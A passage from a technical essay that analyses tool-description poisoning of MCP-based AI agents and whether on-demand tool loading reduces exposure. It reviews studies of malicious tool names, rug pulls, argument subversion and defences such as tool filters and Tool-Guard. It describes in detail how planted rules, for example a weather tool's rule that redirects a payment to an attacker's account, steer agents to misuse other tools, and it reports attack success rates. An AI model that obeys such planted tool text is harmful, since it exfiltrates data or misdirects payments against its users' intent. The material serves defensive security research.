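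Some tools always load as a group. Anthropic's computer-use and browser-use toolsets, which let a model operate a screen or a web browser, each defer and load as a unit, so finding one loads every enabled tool in it. Anthropic wrote those definitions, so this adds tokens but no third-party text. OpenAI's groups are more of a concern because the model can request a whole group instead of a particular function, and can open several groups in one call. Loading a whole namespace hardly matters if all its tools come from one provider, since a hostile provider could have poisoned the one tool the task needs. It matters when a developer has put several providers' tools into one namespace, because a request for one provider's tool could then load another's definition.

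Definitions loaded on demand can also be longer than those loaded up front. Claude Code cuts a tool's description at 4,096 characters if the tool is loaded up front, but at 16,384 if it is loaded through search. The search matches only the first 4,096 characters, so the rest of a long description doesn't affect which queries find the tool. A rule about payments hidden in the later part of a weather tool's description would not make the tool appear in searches for payment tools, but the model would read the rule whenever a weather search loaded the tool.

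### How long a definition stays

Copilot CLI keeps loaded definitions for the rest of the conversation, so the agent needs to look up each tool only once. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs also carry them over to later turns.

With Anthropic's API, a tool's description can change after the search, because the API expands each reference from the catalog sent with the latest request. Suppose the weather service has an innocent description when the user asks for a forecast, and replaces it an hour later. If the application passes on the new version, the API will put it into the conversation in place of the old one. The agent does not have to search again, and nothing prompts it to reconsider the tool.

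Compaction in the Agent SDK, which replaces older messages with a summary, is the only documented way a product unloads definitions by itself. The blog post on Claude Code says that the program instead keeps a list of the loaded tools and restores them after compaction. Anthropic's account is newer and more authoritative, but it covers the SDK, and Claude Code may have behaved differently when the blogger examined it.

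Compaction starts when the conversation gets long, not when a task ends, so in a short session the weather tool is still loaded when the user makes a payment. Even after compaction, a poisoned rule may still influence the model, because the model that writes the summary sees the rule and could record it as one of the user's wishes. The user can avoid this by starting a new conversation for the payment, which clears loaded definitions and old tool output. However, the server instructions and any tools marked to always load come back immediately.

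### What a name can do

Even if a developer closed every other channel, Claude Code's model would still receive the names of the deferred tools. The nearest evidence on how much a name matters comes from *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026). WebMCP is a protocol that lets a website offer tools to an AI agent in the browser. In the study, a hostile script on the page, such as a compromised advertising component, added a malicious tool to the site's real ones. The agents had four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, checking out a shopping cart and updating a graphics driver.

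An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and task data went to the attacker. In the test setup, any call to the tool sent the data automatically, so the success rate is in effect the share of runs in which the agent called it.

| Malicious tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral name that matches no real tool, neutral description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
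| Plausible business name | 55% | 50% | 12% | 39% |
| Name that matches no real tool, description marked as required by policy | 18% | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| Description telling the agent to call it before a real step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% |

The neutral tool was `data_processor`, with a one-line description, and no model ever called it. Lee and colleagues attribute the 39% in the second row to the tool's name alone, with no instructions in the description. But elsewhere they write that the description in that variant included a warning about what might go wrong if the agent skipped the tool. Their example is a tool called `report_formatter`, whose description includes a warning that unformatted reports may display incorrectly. If all the runs had such a warning, the 39% measures the combined effect of the name and the warning.

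A separate experiment in the same paper casts more doubt on the effect of the name. Lee and colleagues gave a tool the businesslike name `audit_logger` and changed one field of its definition at a time. When they changed only the parameter schema, Gemini always called the tool but GPT-5.4 and Claude never did, so the name alone evidently did not attract those two. When they added only a marker that the tool was read-only, the average call rate was 87%, but a tool called `report_auditor` with the same marker reached only 6% in the main experiment. Every result for a single model in the field experiment is a multiple of 20%, which suggests a handful of runs each. The figures show that small changes to a definition can matter a great deal, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the name's effect.

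The study counts calls to the malicious tool rather than measuring a zero-invocation attack, so it gives no evidence that a name can change how an agent uses somebody else's tool. The models also had every tool's full definition in context, since nothing was deferred.

For on-demand loading, the more likely danger is that a tool's name leads the model to load its definition. Suppose the list of deferred tools contains `payment_verification`, from the weather service, and the user asks to pay the plumber. The model may well look the tool up before paying, especially in Claude Code, where it can select a tool by its exact name. That would load the definition, including any rule in it about `make_payment`. Looking a tool up is a smaller step than calling it, so the rate might be higher than the 39%, but it might also be lower because models would have only the name to go on.

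It also seems to matter when a tool appears. When Lee and colleagues added the tool with the commanding description at the start, before the agent had handled any sensitive data, the attack succeeded in 82% of runs. When they added it just before the agent's final action, the rate was 28%. This difference is partly to be expected, because an instruction to do something before a certain step is useless once the agent has taken that step. Still, it suggests that a malicious name listed from the start is more likely to influence the agent than one a server adds halfway through.

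A provider could also give its tool the name of a trusted one. When the malicious tool registered first under a real tool's name, all three models called it in every run. Claude Code makes this harder by putting the server's label in front of each tool name, and users choose the labels for servers they add. The weather service's copy of the payment tool would appear as `mcp__weather__make_payment`, alongside the bank's own tool.

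A tool's name can also contain an instruction, as in the file-name attack by Felendler and colleagues. Claude Code leaves out any tool whose full name exceeds 128 characters. The prefix `mcp__weather__` uses 14, leaving 114 for about twenty short words joined by underscores. That is enough for a simple command, though it would look odd to anyone who read the list. Legitimate tool names are rarely longer than a few words, so a client could set a much lower limit without excluding many of them.

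## The argument that loading less means less exposure

Suppose a developer closes the channels that are always open, so that a provider's text can reach the model only through a search. On-demand loading then seems to offer a simple defence against zero-invocation attacks:

1. Text outside the model's context cannot steer the model.
2. Most poisoned tools are idle in most tasks.
3. A search seldom returns idle tools.
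4. Most zero-invocation attacks therefore fail, because the model never receives the poisoned text.

The conclusion follows, but the premises hold only with qualifications, and an attacker can look for the situations in which they fail.

### What the premises leave out

A definition that never enters the context can't influence the model directly. But something has to go through the catalog to decide what to load, and in some systems that is another language model. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested this design in a gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. A router chose a small set of tools before the agent started. Rai added one poisoned tool, whose description told the router to select it for every task. A general-purpose model acting as the router selected it in all 39 tasks, but never did so with two milder wordings. The strongest wording therefore influenced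 which tools were loaded, even though the agent's own context stayed small.

The claim that most poisoned tools are idle is strongest for a large catalog. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a PayPal deployment with more than 200 MCP servers, where loading every definition up front would place a relevant one among more than 1,700 irrelevant ones. A tool picked at random from such a catalog is almost certainly idle, but attackers don't pick at random. Somebody who wants to take over a server gains more from a popular one, and a hostile provider has every reason to offer something people use. The claim also applies only to single tasks, whereas a loaded definition usually stays in context for the rest of the conversation.

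The claim about the search is wrong as it stands. If a task needs one tool and the search returns five, four are idle. A particular idle tool seldom turns up, though, provided its text doesn't resemble the query. The search can also miss a tool that the task needs and return others instead. This happened often in Rai's tests, where the embedding search that proposed candidates to the router had a recall of 0.65 with 200 tools and 0.44 with 2,000. An agent that doesn't find its tool searches again, and the poisoned tool may appear in any of the new results.

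### Exposure over a session

If a session has $m$ searches, and $p_i$ is the chance that search $i$ returns the poisoned tool, the exposure over the session is

$$E = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)$$

Each factor $1-p_i$ is the chance that search $i$ misses the poisoned tool. The product of these factors is the chance that every search misses it, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that at least one search loads the poisoned text. One load is enough for exposure, since the definition then stays in context.

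If a catalog has 200 tools, one of them poisoned, and each search returns five at random, the chance that a search returns the poisoned tool is $p = 5/200 = 2.5\%$. The chance that it is returned at least once is $1-0.975^3$, or about 7%, after three searches and about 40% after twenty, so exposure grows over a long session even in this favourable case.

Now suppose that 30 of the 200 tools are poisoned. The chance that five random results include none of them is

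$$\frac{170}{200}\cdot\frac{169}{199}\cdot\frac{168}{198}\cdot\frac{167}{197}\cdot\frac{166}{196}\approx 0.44$$

One search therefore has about a 56% chance of exposing the model to a poisoned description, and three searches have about a 91% chance. One hostile provider could supply all thirty poisoned tools, because a single server can offer that many and a client that connects to it normally receives them all.

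The random results are only an illustration. A real search would return an ordinary weather tool for a payment query much less than 2.5% of the time, and a weather tool with a description full of payment terms much more often. Rai's figures show how much wording can change that rate. A version of the router that scores each tool separately normally selected about 2.6 of 42 tools, so a random choice of that size would include any given tool about 6% of the time. The router selected the poisoned tool in 62% of tasks, about ten times the random rate, though this figure is rough because it comes from a single tool in 39 tasks.

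An attacker who can write the description will target a common task. If the task occurs in 30% of sessions, and the search finds the poisoned tool in 90% of those, exposure is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 27\%$. Adding a thousand harmless tools would reduce exposure to almost nothing in the random case, but here it would help only if some of them ranked above the poisoned one in the search.

The formula is exact if each $p_i$ is the chance that search $i$ returns the tool given that the earlier searches did not. Using an average rate for every $p_i$ assumes that the searches are independent, which they rarely are. A tool returned by 20% of searches would appear in 49% of three-search sessions if the searches were independent, but in only 20% if it came up in every search of some sessions and in none of the others.

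### From exposure to successful attacks

A model doesn't always follow a poisoned definition, so the chance of a successful attack is the chance of exposure multiplied by the chance that the attack works once the text is in context. Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 46.7% for poisoned text that alters a parameter, averaged over models from 2025 and earlier. For a current model that resists well, the 1.9% that Shaikh and Montaruli measured for Claude Sonnet 5 can serve as an estimate, although in some of their attacks the agent called the hostile tool.

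| Case | Exposure | Attacks that succeed, at 46.7% | Attacks that succeed, at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front loading | 100% | 46.7% | 1.9% |
| 1 poisoned tool in 200, three random searches | 7% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 30 poisoned tools in 200, three random searches | 91% | 42.7% | 1.7% |
| Description matched to a common task | 27% | 12.6% | 0.5% |

On these numbers, changing the model has a larger effect than changing the loading policy in every row. The two effects multiply, so a developer who makes both changes benefits from both.

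The last row may overstate the benefit of on-demand loading because it treats the rule as harmful in every session under up-front loading. Suppose the poisoned weather tool matches searches for payment tools because its rule is about payments. In the 70% of sessions without a payment, the rule would do nothing even if the model received it. Up-front loading would then let the attack succeed in $0.3 \times 46.7\%$, or 14%, of sessions, compared with 12.6% for on-demand loading. This reduction of a tenth comes entirely from searches that happen to miss the tool.

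### When the definition arrives late

The multiplication assumes that a model follows a definition as often when a search has just loaded it as when it was there from the start. Wang and colleagues measured only definitions that were there from the start. Under on-demand loading, the definition arrives in the middle of the conversation, among a few others. The evidence on whether this changes how often the model follows it is indirect and mixed.

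A poisoned definition may have a stronger effect when it is loaded on demand. Wang and colleagues think attacks work better in tool outputs because these are the most recent text in the context, and OpenAI places newly found definitions in that same position. However, Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of position directly. The attack texts they borrowed from tool outputs also lacked any statement of when to act, which alone could explain why those texts failed in descriptions.

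*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) suggests that a tool description can have a stronger effect when it is placed early. It measured how often small open models called a legitimate tool, with no attack involved. Moving the tool's description into the system turn, where up-front definitions usually go, shifted each model's highest call rate by 0.24 to 0.51. In one of the two task domains, the move made Qwen3-8B call the tool every time, whatever the wording of the prompt. Position therefore matters a good deal, at least for small models, but which placement is stronger may depend on the model.

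The number of legitimate definitions loaded alongside a poisoned one probably matters less. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), a study of descriptions that trick agents into choosing a hostile tool, the attack success rate fell only moderately as more legitimate tools with the same function were added. Loading fewer of them should therefore not raise the rate much. The number of hostile tools had a clearer effect, and the rate reached 95.03% with three of them. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the hostile tool, so these results are only a loose guide to descriptions that work without the tool being called.

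If one tool in 200 is poisoned and the search results are random, a poisoned definition loaded late would have to succeed about 14 times as often to cancel the benefit of on-demand loading. That is impossible from a starting success rate of 46.7%, because the rate can't go above 100%. With 30 poisoned tools, a rise from 46.7% to 51% would cancel the benefit.

Lee and colleagues saw lower rates when they added a hostile tool just before an agent's final action, but an on-demand search gives little protection of this kind. The agent searches for a payment tool before it pays, so any hostile tool returned with `make_payment` arrives in time to influence the payment.

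### Reading a tool and calling it

People sometimes add a second claim, that an agent can't misuse a tool it hasn't loaded. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes this claim about OpenParallax, an open-source personal agent. The model starts with only `load_tools` and a list of tool groups with their descriptions, then loads the groups the task requires. Fokou calls this dynamic tool surface reduction and presents it as a "temporal" application of least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the rights it needs. If the user asks for a summary and the agent loads no tools, an attacker who takes control of the agent at that moment has nothing to call.

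But the agent loads tools itself. A call to `load_tools` runs inside the agent's process and skips Shield, the component that checks every action before OpenParallax carries it out, because loading a tool doesn't execute anything. Fokou also assumes that an attacker may control the agent at any time. Such an attacker could have the agent load the payment group and then call a payment tool, so the restriction adds only one step to the attack. The main protection is Shield, which checks each call no matter which groups the agent has loaded.

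Fokou's evaluation doesn't measure how much protection the loading step adds. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of the 280 attack cases, but the test program sent harmful tool calls directly to Shield, bypassing both the model and the loading step.

OpenParallax does enforce the limit for sub-agents, which handle parts of a task for the main agent. They have no `load_tools`. The main agent names their tool groups when it creates them, and the trusted part of the program supplies only those definitions. A hijacked sub-agent can't give itself more tools, although a hijacked main agent could still choose the wrong groups for it.

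Anthropic's tool search gives the model the same freedom as `load_tools`. A deferred tool is one the model hasn't read yet but can still find through search and use. According to Anthropic's *Tool reference*, if a developer instead disables a tool in a toolset, Claude doesn't receive it, and the application should return an error if Claude names it anyway.

| State of the tool | Does the model have its definition? | Can the agent call it? |
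|---|---|---|
| Loaded and permitted | Yes | Yes |
| Loaded, but a permission rule refuses every call | Yes | No |
| Deferred | Only after a search returns it | Yes, after a search |
| Disabled | No | No |

Zero-invocation attacks work well in the situation shown in the second row. Deferral limits which tool descriptions the model reads but not which tools it can call, so a developer who wants to limit both has to set both controls.

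Deferral can still slow down an attack that needs an extra tool. Altering the plumber's payment takes only `make_payment`, which the agent loads because the user asked for a payment. Following a rule to read a private file first also takes a file tool. If that tool is deferred, the agent has to search for it. The search can fail, and it leaves a log entry unrelated to the user's request.

A filter that picks the tools once and allows no further search would block the extra step entirely. In practice, filters often let the agent reach tools outside the chosen set. When Rai's router omits a tool the task needs, the gateway lets the agent search the full catalog and, if that fails, ask for more tools up to twice. This is sensible because routers make mistakes, but it means the router's choice does not strictly limit which tools the agent can reach. Rai concludes that no router's output should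 serve as an authorization decision.

### When the task needs the poisoned tool

Loading tools on demand protects against idle tools, so an attacker can avoid this defence by poisoning a tool that the user wants. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a subtle form of this attack in *Subverting Tool Arguments*. The poisoned tool does what the user asked for, but the attacker words its description so that the agent fills in one argument with the attacker's value. An agent asked to summarise a project report might open a private file instead. The tool's code and parameter schema stay the same, and the agent calls it once, as expected.

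Dai and colleagues produced such descriptions by having a language model repeatedly revise an honest one, based on a test agent's responses to made-up requests. They then tested the results on new requests for 109 tasks from three benchmarks. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent used the attacker's value and none of five detection tools flagged the description.

| Benchmark | Average over six models | GPT-5.6-Luna |
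|---|---|---|
| MCP Security Bench | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 81.5% | 77.8% |
| MCPTox | 63.8% | 62.7% |

Dai and colleagues attribute the lower rates on MCPTox to its requests, which specify the value the user wants, such as the exact path of a file. Requests in the other two benchmarks leave the value open, so the description doesn't have to override a choice the user has made. Naming the plumber's account in the request would make the attack harder, but judging by these figures, the attack would still often succeed.

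The highest rates are based on little data. Those for MCP Security Bench differ by multiples of 6.25 points, which implies 16 tasks. None of the six models came from Anthropic, whose models had resisted known attacks best in July. Still, several of the six are from 2026, so outdated models can't explain these results, as they can many of the earlier measurements.

Other defences helped only somewhat. With Qwen3.8-27B, combining four kinds of defence, including the detectors and a filter on the arguments of outgoing calls, left attack success rates between 51% and 81%. Training the model to resist the attack cut the rate from 84.4% to 37.8%, but the model then chose the right tool for 78.0% of ordinary requests, down from 93.3%.

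On-demand loading hardly affects this attack. An honest search returns the tool because its function fits the request, so $p$ is close to 1 whenever the attack could work. In other sessions the search may well keep the definition out, but the agent would not have called the tool in those sessions anyway, so the altered argument would have done no harm. Measured exposure would fall while the number of successful attacks stayed about the same. The main exception is a hostile copy of a popular tool, which has to rank above the original before the agent can choose it.

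### When a definition changes after approval

A provider can also offer an honest tool, wait for users to approve it, and then change it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) calls this a rug pull. Its example is a wallpaper tool that gets permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture, and weeks later starts uploading financial documents. The tool's name and version number stay the same, so the client doesn't ask the user to approve it again. The change can be in the server's code, which no loading policy affects, or in the description.

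Clients can't treat every change as hostile. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for a server to change its tools during a session. A code editor's server might offer different tools for different file types, and some tools may appear only after the user grants a permission.

On-demand loading determines whether the model receives a tool's definition, but it doesn't check that the definition is the one the user approved. The provider may change the definition after approval. If the tool isn't used and its new text matches no query, the model is unlikely to receive that text. But the provider can change how often the search returns the tool by rewriting its description. A description that mentioned only the weather when the user installed the tool could mention payments a month later, and the search would then return the tool for payment tasks. Any estimate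 of exposure based on the original description would be out of date.

Bhatt and colleagues propose that providers sign each definition cryptographically and give every change a new version number. The client would keep a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved text, and ask the user to approve the tool again if the hash no longer matched. The check would work the same way for loaded and deferred tools, so it could run alongside tool search. But a signature shows only who wrote a definition and that nobody else has altered it. A provider who was hostile from the start could sign a poisoned description, and the user would have to notice the poisoned text when approving the tool.

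## What experiments show about hiding tools from the model

No published experiment appears to have tested tool search or deferred loading against poisoned descriptions. A researcher could easily test this by giving an agent a catalog that includes poisoned tools, running the same tasks with every definition loaded and again with the definitions deferred, and comparing the attack success rates. Until someone does, any estimate of the protection has to rest on arithmetic and on experiments with related designs.

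Rai's gateway comes closest to this defence in one respect, because the poisoned text was in a tool description and a router chose a few tools for the agent. But Rai measured how often the router selected the poisoned tool, not what an agent did after receiving it. Most of the other evidence comes from filters that choose the tools once, before the agent starts, whereas an agent with a search tool can look for more tools at any point in the task.

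### Filters against hostile tool outputs

Most of these experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with 97 user tasks in which agents handle simulated email, calendars, Slack messages, travel bookings and a bank account. The attacker can't change the tools but can hide instructions in data that a tool returns, such as an email or a calendar entry.

One of AgentDojo's defences is a tool filter. Before the agent starts, the application asks a language model which tools the user's task requires, and the agent can use only those. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) re-scored the published runs for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, using 76 of the 97 tasks. The attack succeeded in 45.7% of runs without a defence and 6.5% with the filter. The agent did no worse on harmless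 tasks when the filter was used.

One task shows why a filter can work so well. The user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The event's description contains an instruction to send an email to the attacker, and the unprotected agent sent it. But the task needs only calendar and contact tools. If a filter leaves out `send_email`, the agent still reads the instruction but can't carry it out.

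The filter protects the agent here by limiting what it can call, which on-demand loading doesn't do, and the hostile text reaches the model either way. The 6.5% is therefore evidence for restricting an agent's permissions, but weak evidence about the effect of keeping poisoned definitions out of context. Li and colleagues also note that attack texts written for tool outputs mostly fail in tool descriptions.

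A filter of this kind has two inherent weaknesses. First, it can't block an attack that uses the same tools as the user's task. If a user asks the agent to summarise meeting notes from the inbox and send them to a manager, the agent has to be able to read and send email, which is all an attacker needs to steal a private message. The plumber's payment has the same problem, since `make_payment` has to be available. Second, the filter has to choose tools before anyone knows what the task involves. If a user writes "do what Anna asks in her email", the filter may leave out a tool the agent needs, or keep so many that it hardly restricts anything.

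Tighter limits can stop more attacks, but they also block more harmless work. Shavit had a model write a plan for each task, listing the permitted tools, limits on their arguments and the order of the steps. Replaying the old runs against these plans brought the attack success rate down to 3.3%, but the plans also flagged something in 40% of the harmless tasks. The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, and the rules about order caused the most trouble. When Shavit dropped the rules about order and let the agent freely read the user's own data, 4.3% of attacks succeeded and 8.8% of harmless tasks ran into a block. These figures come from replays, so they assume that a blocked agent doesn't find another way to do the same thing.

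Rai also ran a small test of attacks through tool outputs, with Qwen3.8-27B as the agent. The attack succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs when the agent had every tool, and in none when a router had chosen about 2.4 tools for it. According to Rai, this was mostly because the agent usually couldn't call the tools the attacker needed. The test had six tasks, and only one style of attack worked on any configuration, so the results illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

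### A persistent attacker and a real coding agent

The AgentDojo runs used one fixed attack text, but a real attacker can try many. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this automatically. The program plants an attack text, records which tools the agent calls, and keeps the text if it leads to a new sequence of calls. A language model then rewrites the kept texts to make the harmful step look like a necessary part of the user's task. If the user wants a bug fixed, the new text might say that the fix depends on the contents of a secret file.

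Zhang and colleagues tested four defences against this program on 31 AgentDojo tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They counted an attack goal as reached if at least one of up to 100 runs achieved it, so their figures are higher than an ordinary attack success rate would be. The program reached 69.7% of the goals without a defence and 17.4% with a tool filter. With the filter, the agent completed 81.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 85.0% without a defence. Repeating the user's request after each tool call had more than halved the success of a simpler attack method, but this program still reached 65.2% of its goals. A classifier that looked for injected instructions reduced that figure to 21.6%, but it also cut the completion of harmless tasks to 50.4%.

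They then added a filter to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. The agent had to fix a bug in Django, a widely used web framework, and run a security scan on the result. The scanning tool came from an MCP server the attacker controlled, and the tool's output contained the attack text. The attacker had ten goals, such as sending the contents of a secret file to a web address, saving the agent's API key somewhere else or changing the computer's hosts file, which determines where web addresses lead.

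The program reached nine of the ten goals without the filter and five with it. A simpler method, which rewrote attack texts without using the recorded tool calls, reached six without the filter and three with it. The agent produced a patch every time, with or without the filter.

The filter helped less here than in the AgentDojo tests, probably in large part because of the task. An agent that fixes bugs must be able to read and edit files and often run commands, which is most of what the attacker needs. Two of the five attack goals that survived the filter were copying out a secret file and replacing passwords in the repository, which take little more than file access and a way to send data.

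The counts are also rough. The simpler method planted a malicious shortcut in the user's shell settings with the filter on but failed to with the filter off. A filter can't make that attack easier, so some of the differences between these small counts must be due to chance.

### Filters against poisoned descriptions

The study closest to the zero-invocation attack is *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). It uses AgentDojo's tasks but moves the attack into the tool descriptions. The paper calls this cross-tool description poisoning, because the text in one tool's description makes the agent misuse another tool.

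The poisoned tools were chosen from those that agents use least and that look least sensitive, and their code was left unchanged. The attack targeted the tools that agents use most and that can do real harm, with one goal in each of the four environments: sending money to the attacker, forwarding emails, posting messages to a channel for leaked data, and booking a particular hotel. In one example, the description of a tool that reports an account balance included an official-looking security notice saying that the agent had to make a transfer first.

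Shi and colleagues say that they poisoned about 40% of the tools, but their counts add up to 47%: 5 of 11 tools in each of the banking and Slack environments, 12 of 24 in travel and 12 of 27 in the workspace. A user is likely to encounter a far smaller share, unless one hostile provider supplies a large part of the catalog.

The agent ran on GPT-4o. The paper reports percentages, but each one corresponds to a whole number of tasks, and the counts make it easier to see where the filter worked:

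| Environment | Tasks | Successful attacks, no filter | Successful attacks, filter | Harmless tasks completed, no filter | Harmless tasks completed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 7 | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| Slack | 21 | 14 | 5 | 17 | 16 |
| Travel | 20 | 18 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| Workspace | 40 | 2 | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| Total | 97 | 41 (42.3%) | 10 (10.3%) | 76 (78.4%) | 67 (69.1%) |

The filter stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would have worked. But the agent also completed nine fewer harmless tasks, eight of them in the workspace, where the attack had rarely worked even without the filter. Part of that drop may be noise, since the undefended agent's score on harmless tasks varied from 73.2% to 80.4% between the paper's experiments, but the score with the filter was below that whole range.

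Other defences did worse:

| Defence | ASR without it | ASR with it | Harmless tasks completed without it | Harmless tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt telling the model to ignore injected text | 42.3% | 19.6% | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| Tool filter | 42.3% | 10.3% | 78.4% | 69.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 39.2% | 43.3% | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Drift | 20.6% | 24.7% | 76.3% | 68.0% |
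| Progent | 32.0% | 19.6% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

Drift and Progent generate rules for what the agent may do and then enforce them. Shi and colleagues added text to the poisoned descriptions to mislead the models that write those rules, so the results for these two systems aren't directly comparable with the others. They conclude that the attack success rate with existing defences remains "relatively high", which is fair for most of them, but the tool filter did much better than the rest.

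### Why some attacks got past the filter

In Shavit's figures, the filter removed 86% of successful attacks, compared with 76% in this study. The difference is only about four attacks, since ten succeeded in this study and about six would have succeeded at 86%. The two sets of runs also used different attacks and task sets, so chance and small differences in the set-up could account for much of the gap.

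A filter is still probably weaker against poisoned descriptions, because the model that does the filtering has to read them to decide which tools fit the task. A notice claiming that every balance check requires a transfer could persuade it that the task needs the payment tool, which the agent would otherwise not have received. Rai's router shows that a description can control a selecting model in this way, at least if the wording is blunt enough. Shi and colleagues don't report which tools their filter kept, so it's unclear how many of the ten successes happened like this.

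The attacker's target also matters. Users of a bank account or a Slack workspace often want to send money or post messages, so even a perfect filter will often keep the tools for doing so. Eight of the ten attacks that got through were in these two environments, which also have the smallest catalogs, with 11 tools each, 5 of them poisoned. A filter that kept three tools at random would include at least one poisoned tool 88% of the time. A real filter does better because few tasks needed the poisoned tools, but it has little room for error when so much of a small catalog is poisoned.

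On-demand loading would probably do better than the filter in some of these respects and worse in others. A keyword search only matches words, so a poisoned description can't simply instruct it to select the tool. If one tool in several hundred is poisoned, the search would also return far fewer poisoned definitions than a filter would let through from a catalog where nearly half the tools are poisoned.

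But the filter in this study removed both some of the poisoned descriptions and some of the tools that the attack needed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Deferral has only the first effect, since the agent can still search for a tool it lacks. The 10.3% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for tool search, and nobody has measured which.

The small number of tools in the test environments also makes these results harder to apply. AgentDojo's four environments have between 11 and 28 tools each. Copilot CLI only starts to defer tools at roughly 30, so it would load every definition up front in all four.

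### Tool-Guard: keeping descriptions apart

Shi and colleagues propose a defence of their own, called Tool-Guard, which separates tools from one another instead of removing them. It sorts the tools into two groups, an "Influenced" list and an "Others" list. At the start, every tool is on the Others list. The system then goes through the same cycle for each step of the task:

1. It asks the planning model for the next action twice, once with only the descriptions from the Influenced list and once with only those from the Others list. Each time, the model can also answer that no tool is suitable.
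2. If one of the two answers is a tool call, the system takes that one. If both are, it picks one by a fixed rule or at random. If neither is, the task ends.
3. Two checks, each a separate question to a language model, examine the call before it runs. One asks whether the tool plausibly serves the user's request. The other asks whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier results.
4. If the call passes, the system runs it. If not, the system moves the tool to the Influenced list and plans the step again, with at most three attempts for the same call.

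In the example with the bank and the weather service, the rule in the description of `get_weather` would lead the model to call `make_payment` with the attacker's account on its first attempt to pay the plumber. The second check should reject the call, because that account appears neither in the user's request nor in any earlier result. `make_payment` then moves to the Influenced list, even though it is the bank's genuine tool. On the next attempt, the model that plans the payment no longer has the weather tool's description in its context, so it should use the plumber's account. The weather tool remains available on the other list.

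The same method can sort whole MCP servers instead of individual tools, which keeps one provider's text away from another provider's tools. It would also work with on-demand loading, by dividing up the definitions a search has loaded.

Tool-Guard reduced attack success sharply on all five models that Shi and colleagues tested on AgentDojo:

| Model | ASR without Tool-Guard | ASR with Tool-Guard | Harmless tasks completed without it | Harmless tasks completed with it |
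|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 2.1% | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% | 1.0% | 69.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% | 1.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

The reported results were similar on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which has more than 400 tools. Five repeated runs with GPT-4o averaged an attack success rate of 1.5%, so the low figures aren't due to chance.

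These results are easier to get in this test than they would be in practice. The attacker's account number in the paper's example begins with "EVIL", and the prompt for the second check tells the model to look for accounts with "attacker-like patterns" and to approve anything that isn't clearly suspicious. A real attacker would use an ordinary account number. Shi and colleagues also tried stricter checks that reject a call by default, and the attack success rate stayed near zero. This shows that the defence also works with stricter checks, but not that either version would catch an account number that looks normal.

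Tool-Guard was also tested against attackers who knew how it worked. The strongest of these attacks, which automatically refined the poisoned descriptions, succeeded in 2.1% of runs. However, this test used GPT-4o-mini, where the same attack succeeded in only 15.5% of runs with no defence. A test on GPT-4o, which was much easier to attack, would have been more informative.

### What it costs, and what the checks do

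On AgentDojo's harmless tasks, GPT-4o-mini used 0.84 million tokens in total without a defence and 1.22 million with Tool-Guard, an increase of 45%. With the tool filter it used only 0.49 million, because it had fewer descriptions to process at every step.

Tool-Guard makes tasks take about 3.7 times as long. An average harmless banking task took 14.8 seconds instead of 4.0, and a travel task 40.5 instead of 11.7. A step that normally takes one request to a model can take up to four, two for planning and two for checking. Token use increases less than runtime, presumably because the two planning requests divide the tool descriptions between them. Progent added only about 20% to the runtime, and Drift made tasks take 7.3 times as long.

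Shi and colleagues tested two reduced versions of Tool-Guard with GPT-4o to find out which part makes it effective. Both kept the checks. One dropped the two lists, and the other hid the tools on the Influenced list from the planning model instead of giving them a separate planning request.

| Version | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tool-Guard | 72.2% | 58.8% | 2.1% |
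| Checks, with suspect tools hidden | 62.9% | 41.2% | 3.1% |
| Checks only | 55.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |

Attacks succeed equally rarely with and without the two lists, so the checks provide nearly all the security. The lists let the agent finish more of its work after a check rejects a call.

The system may not have kept the two lists strictly apart. The method section describes two separate planning requests, but the planning prompt in the paper's appendix contains both lists and tells the model to choose a tool from only one. If the experiments used that prompt, the poisoned descriptions were in the same context as the tools they targeted, and only an instruction kept them apart. The low attack success rates would still be valid, because they come from the checks, but they wouldn't show that separating the descriptions stops the attack.

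Hiding suspect tools cut the completion of harmless tasks from 72% to 63%. This version hides the tool that the agent tried to call, not the one with the poisoned description. In the plumber's case, it would hide the bank's `make_payment` and leave the weather tool's rule in context. Even with no attack, a check sometimes rejects a legitimate call, and the agent then loses a tool it needs. On-demand loading holds back tools that nobody has asked for yet, and the agent can still find them, so the nine-point drop doesn't measure how much on-demand loading would reduce task completion. It does show how much a defence can reduce completion by removing a tool after one suspicious call.

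### Older models and stronger attacks

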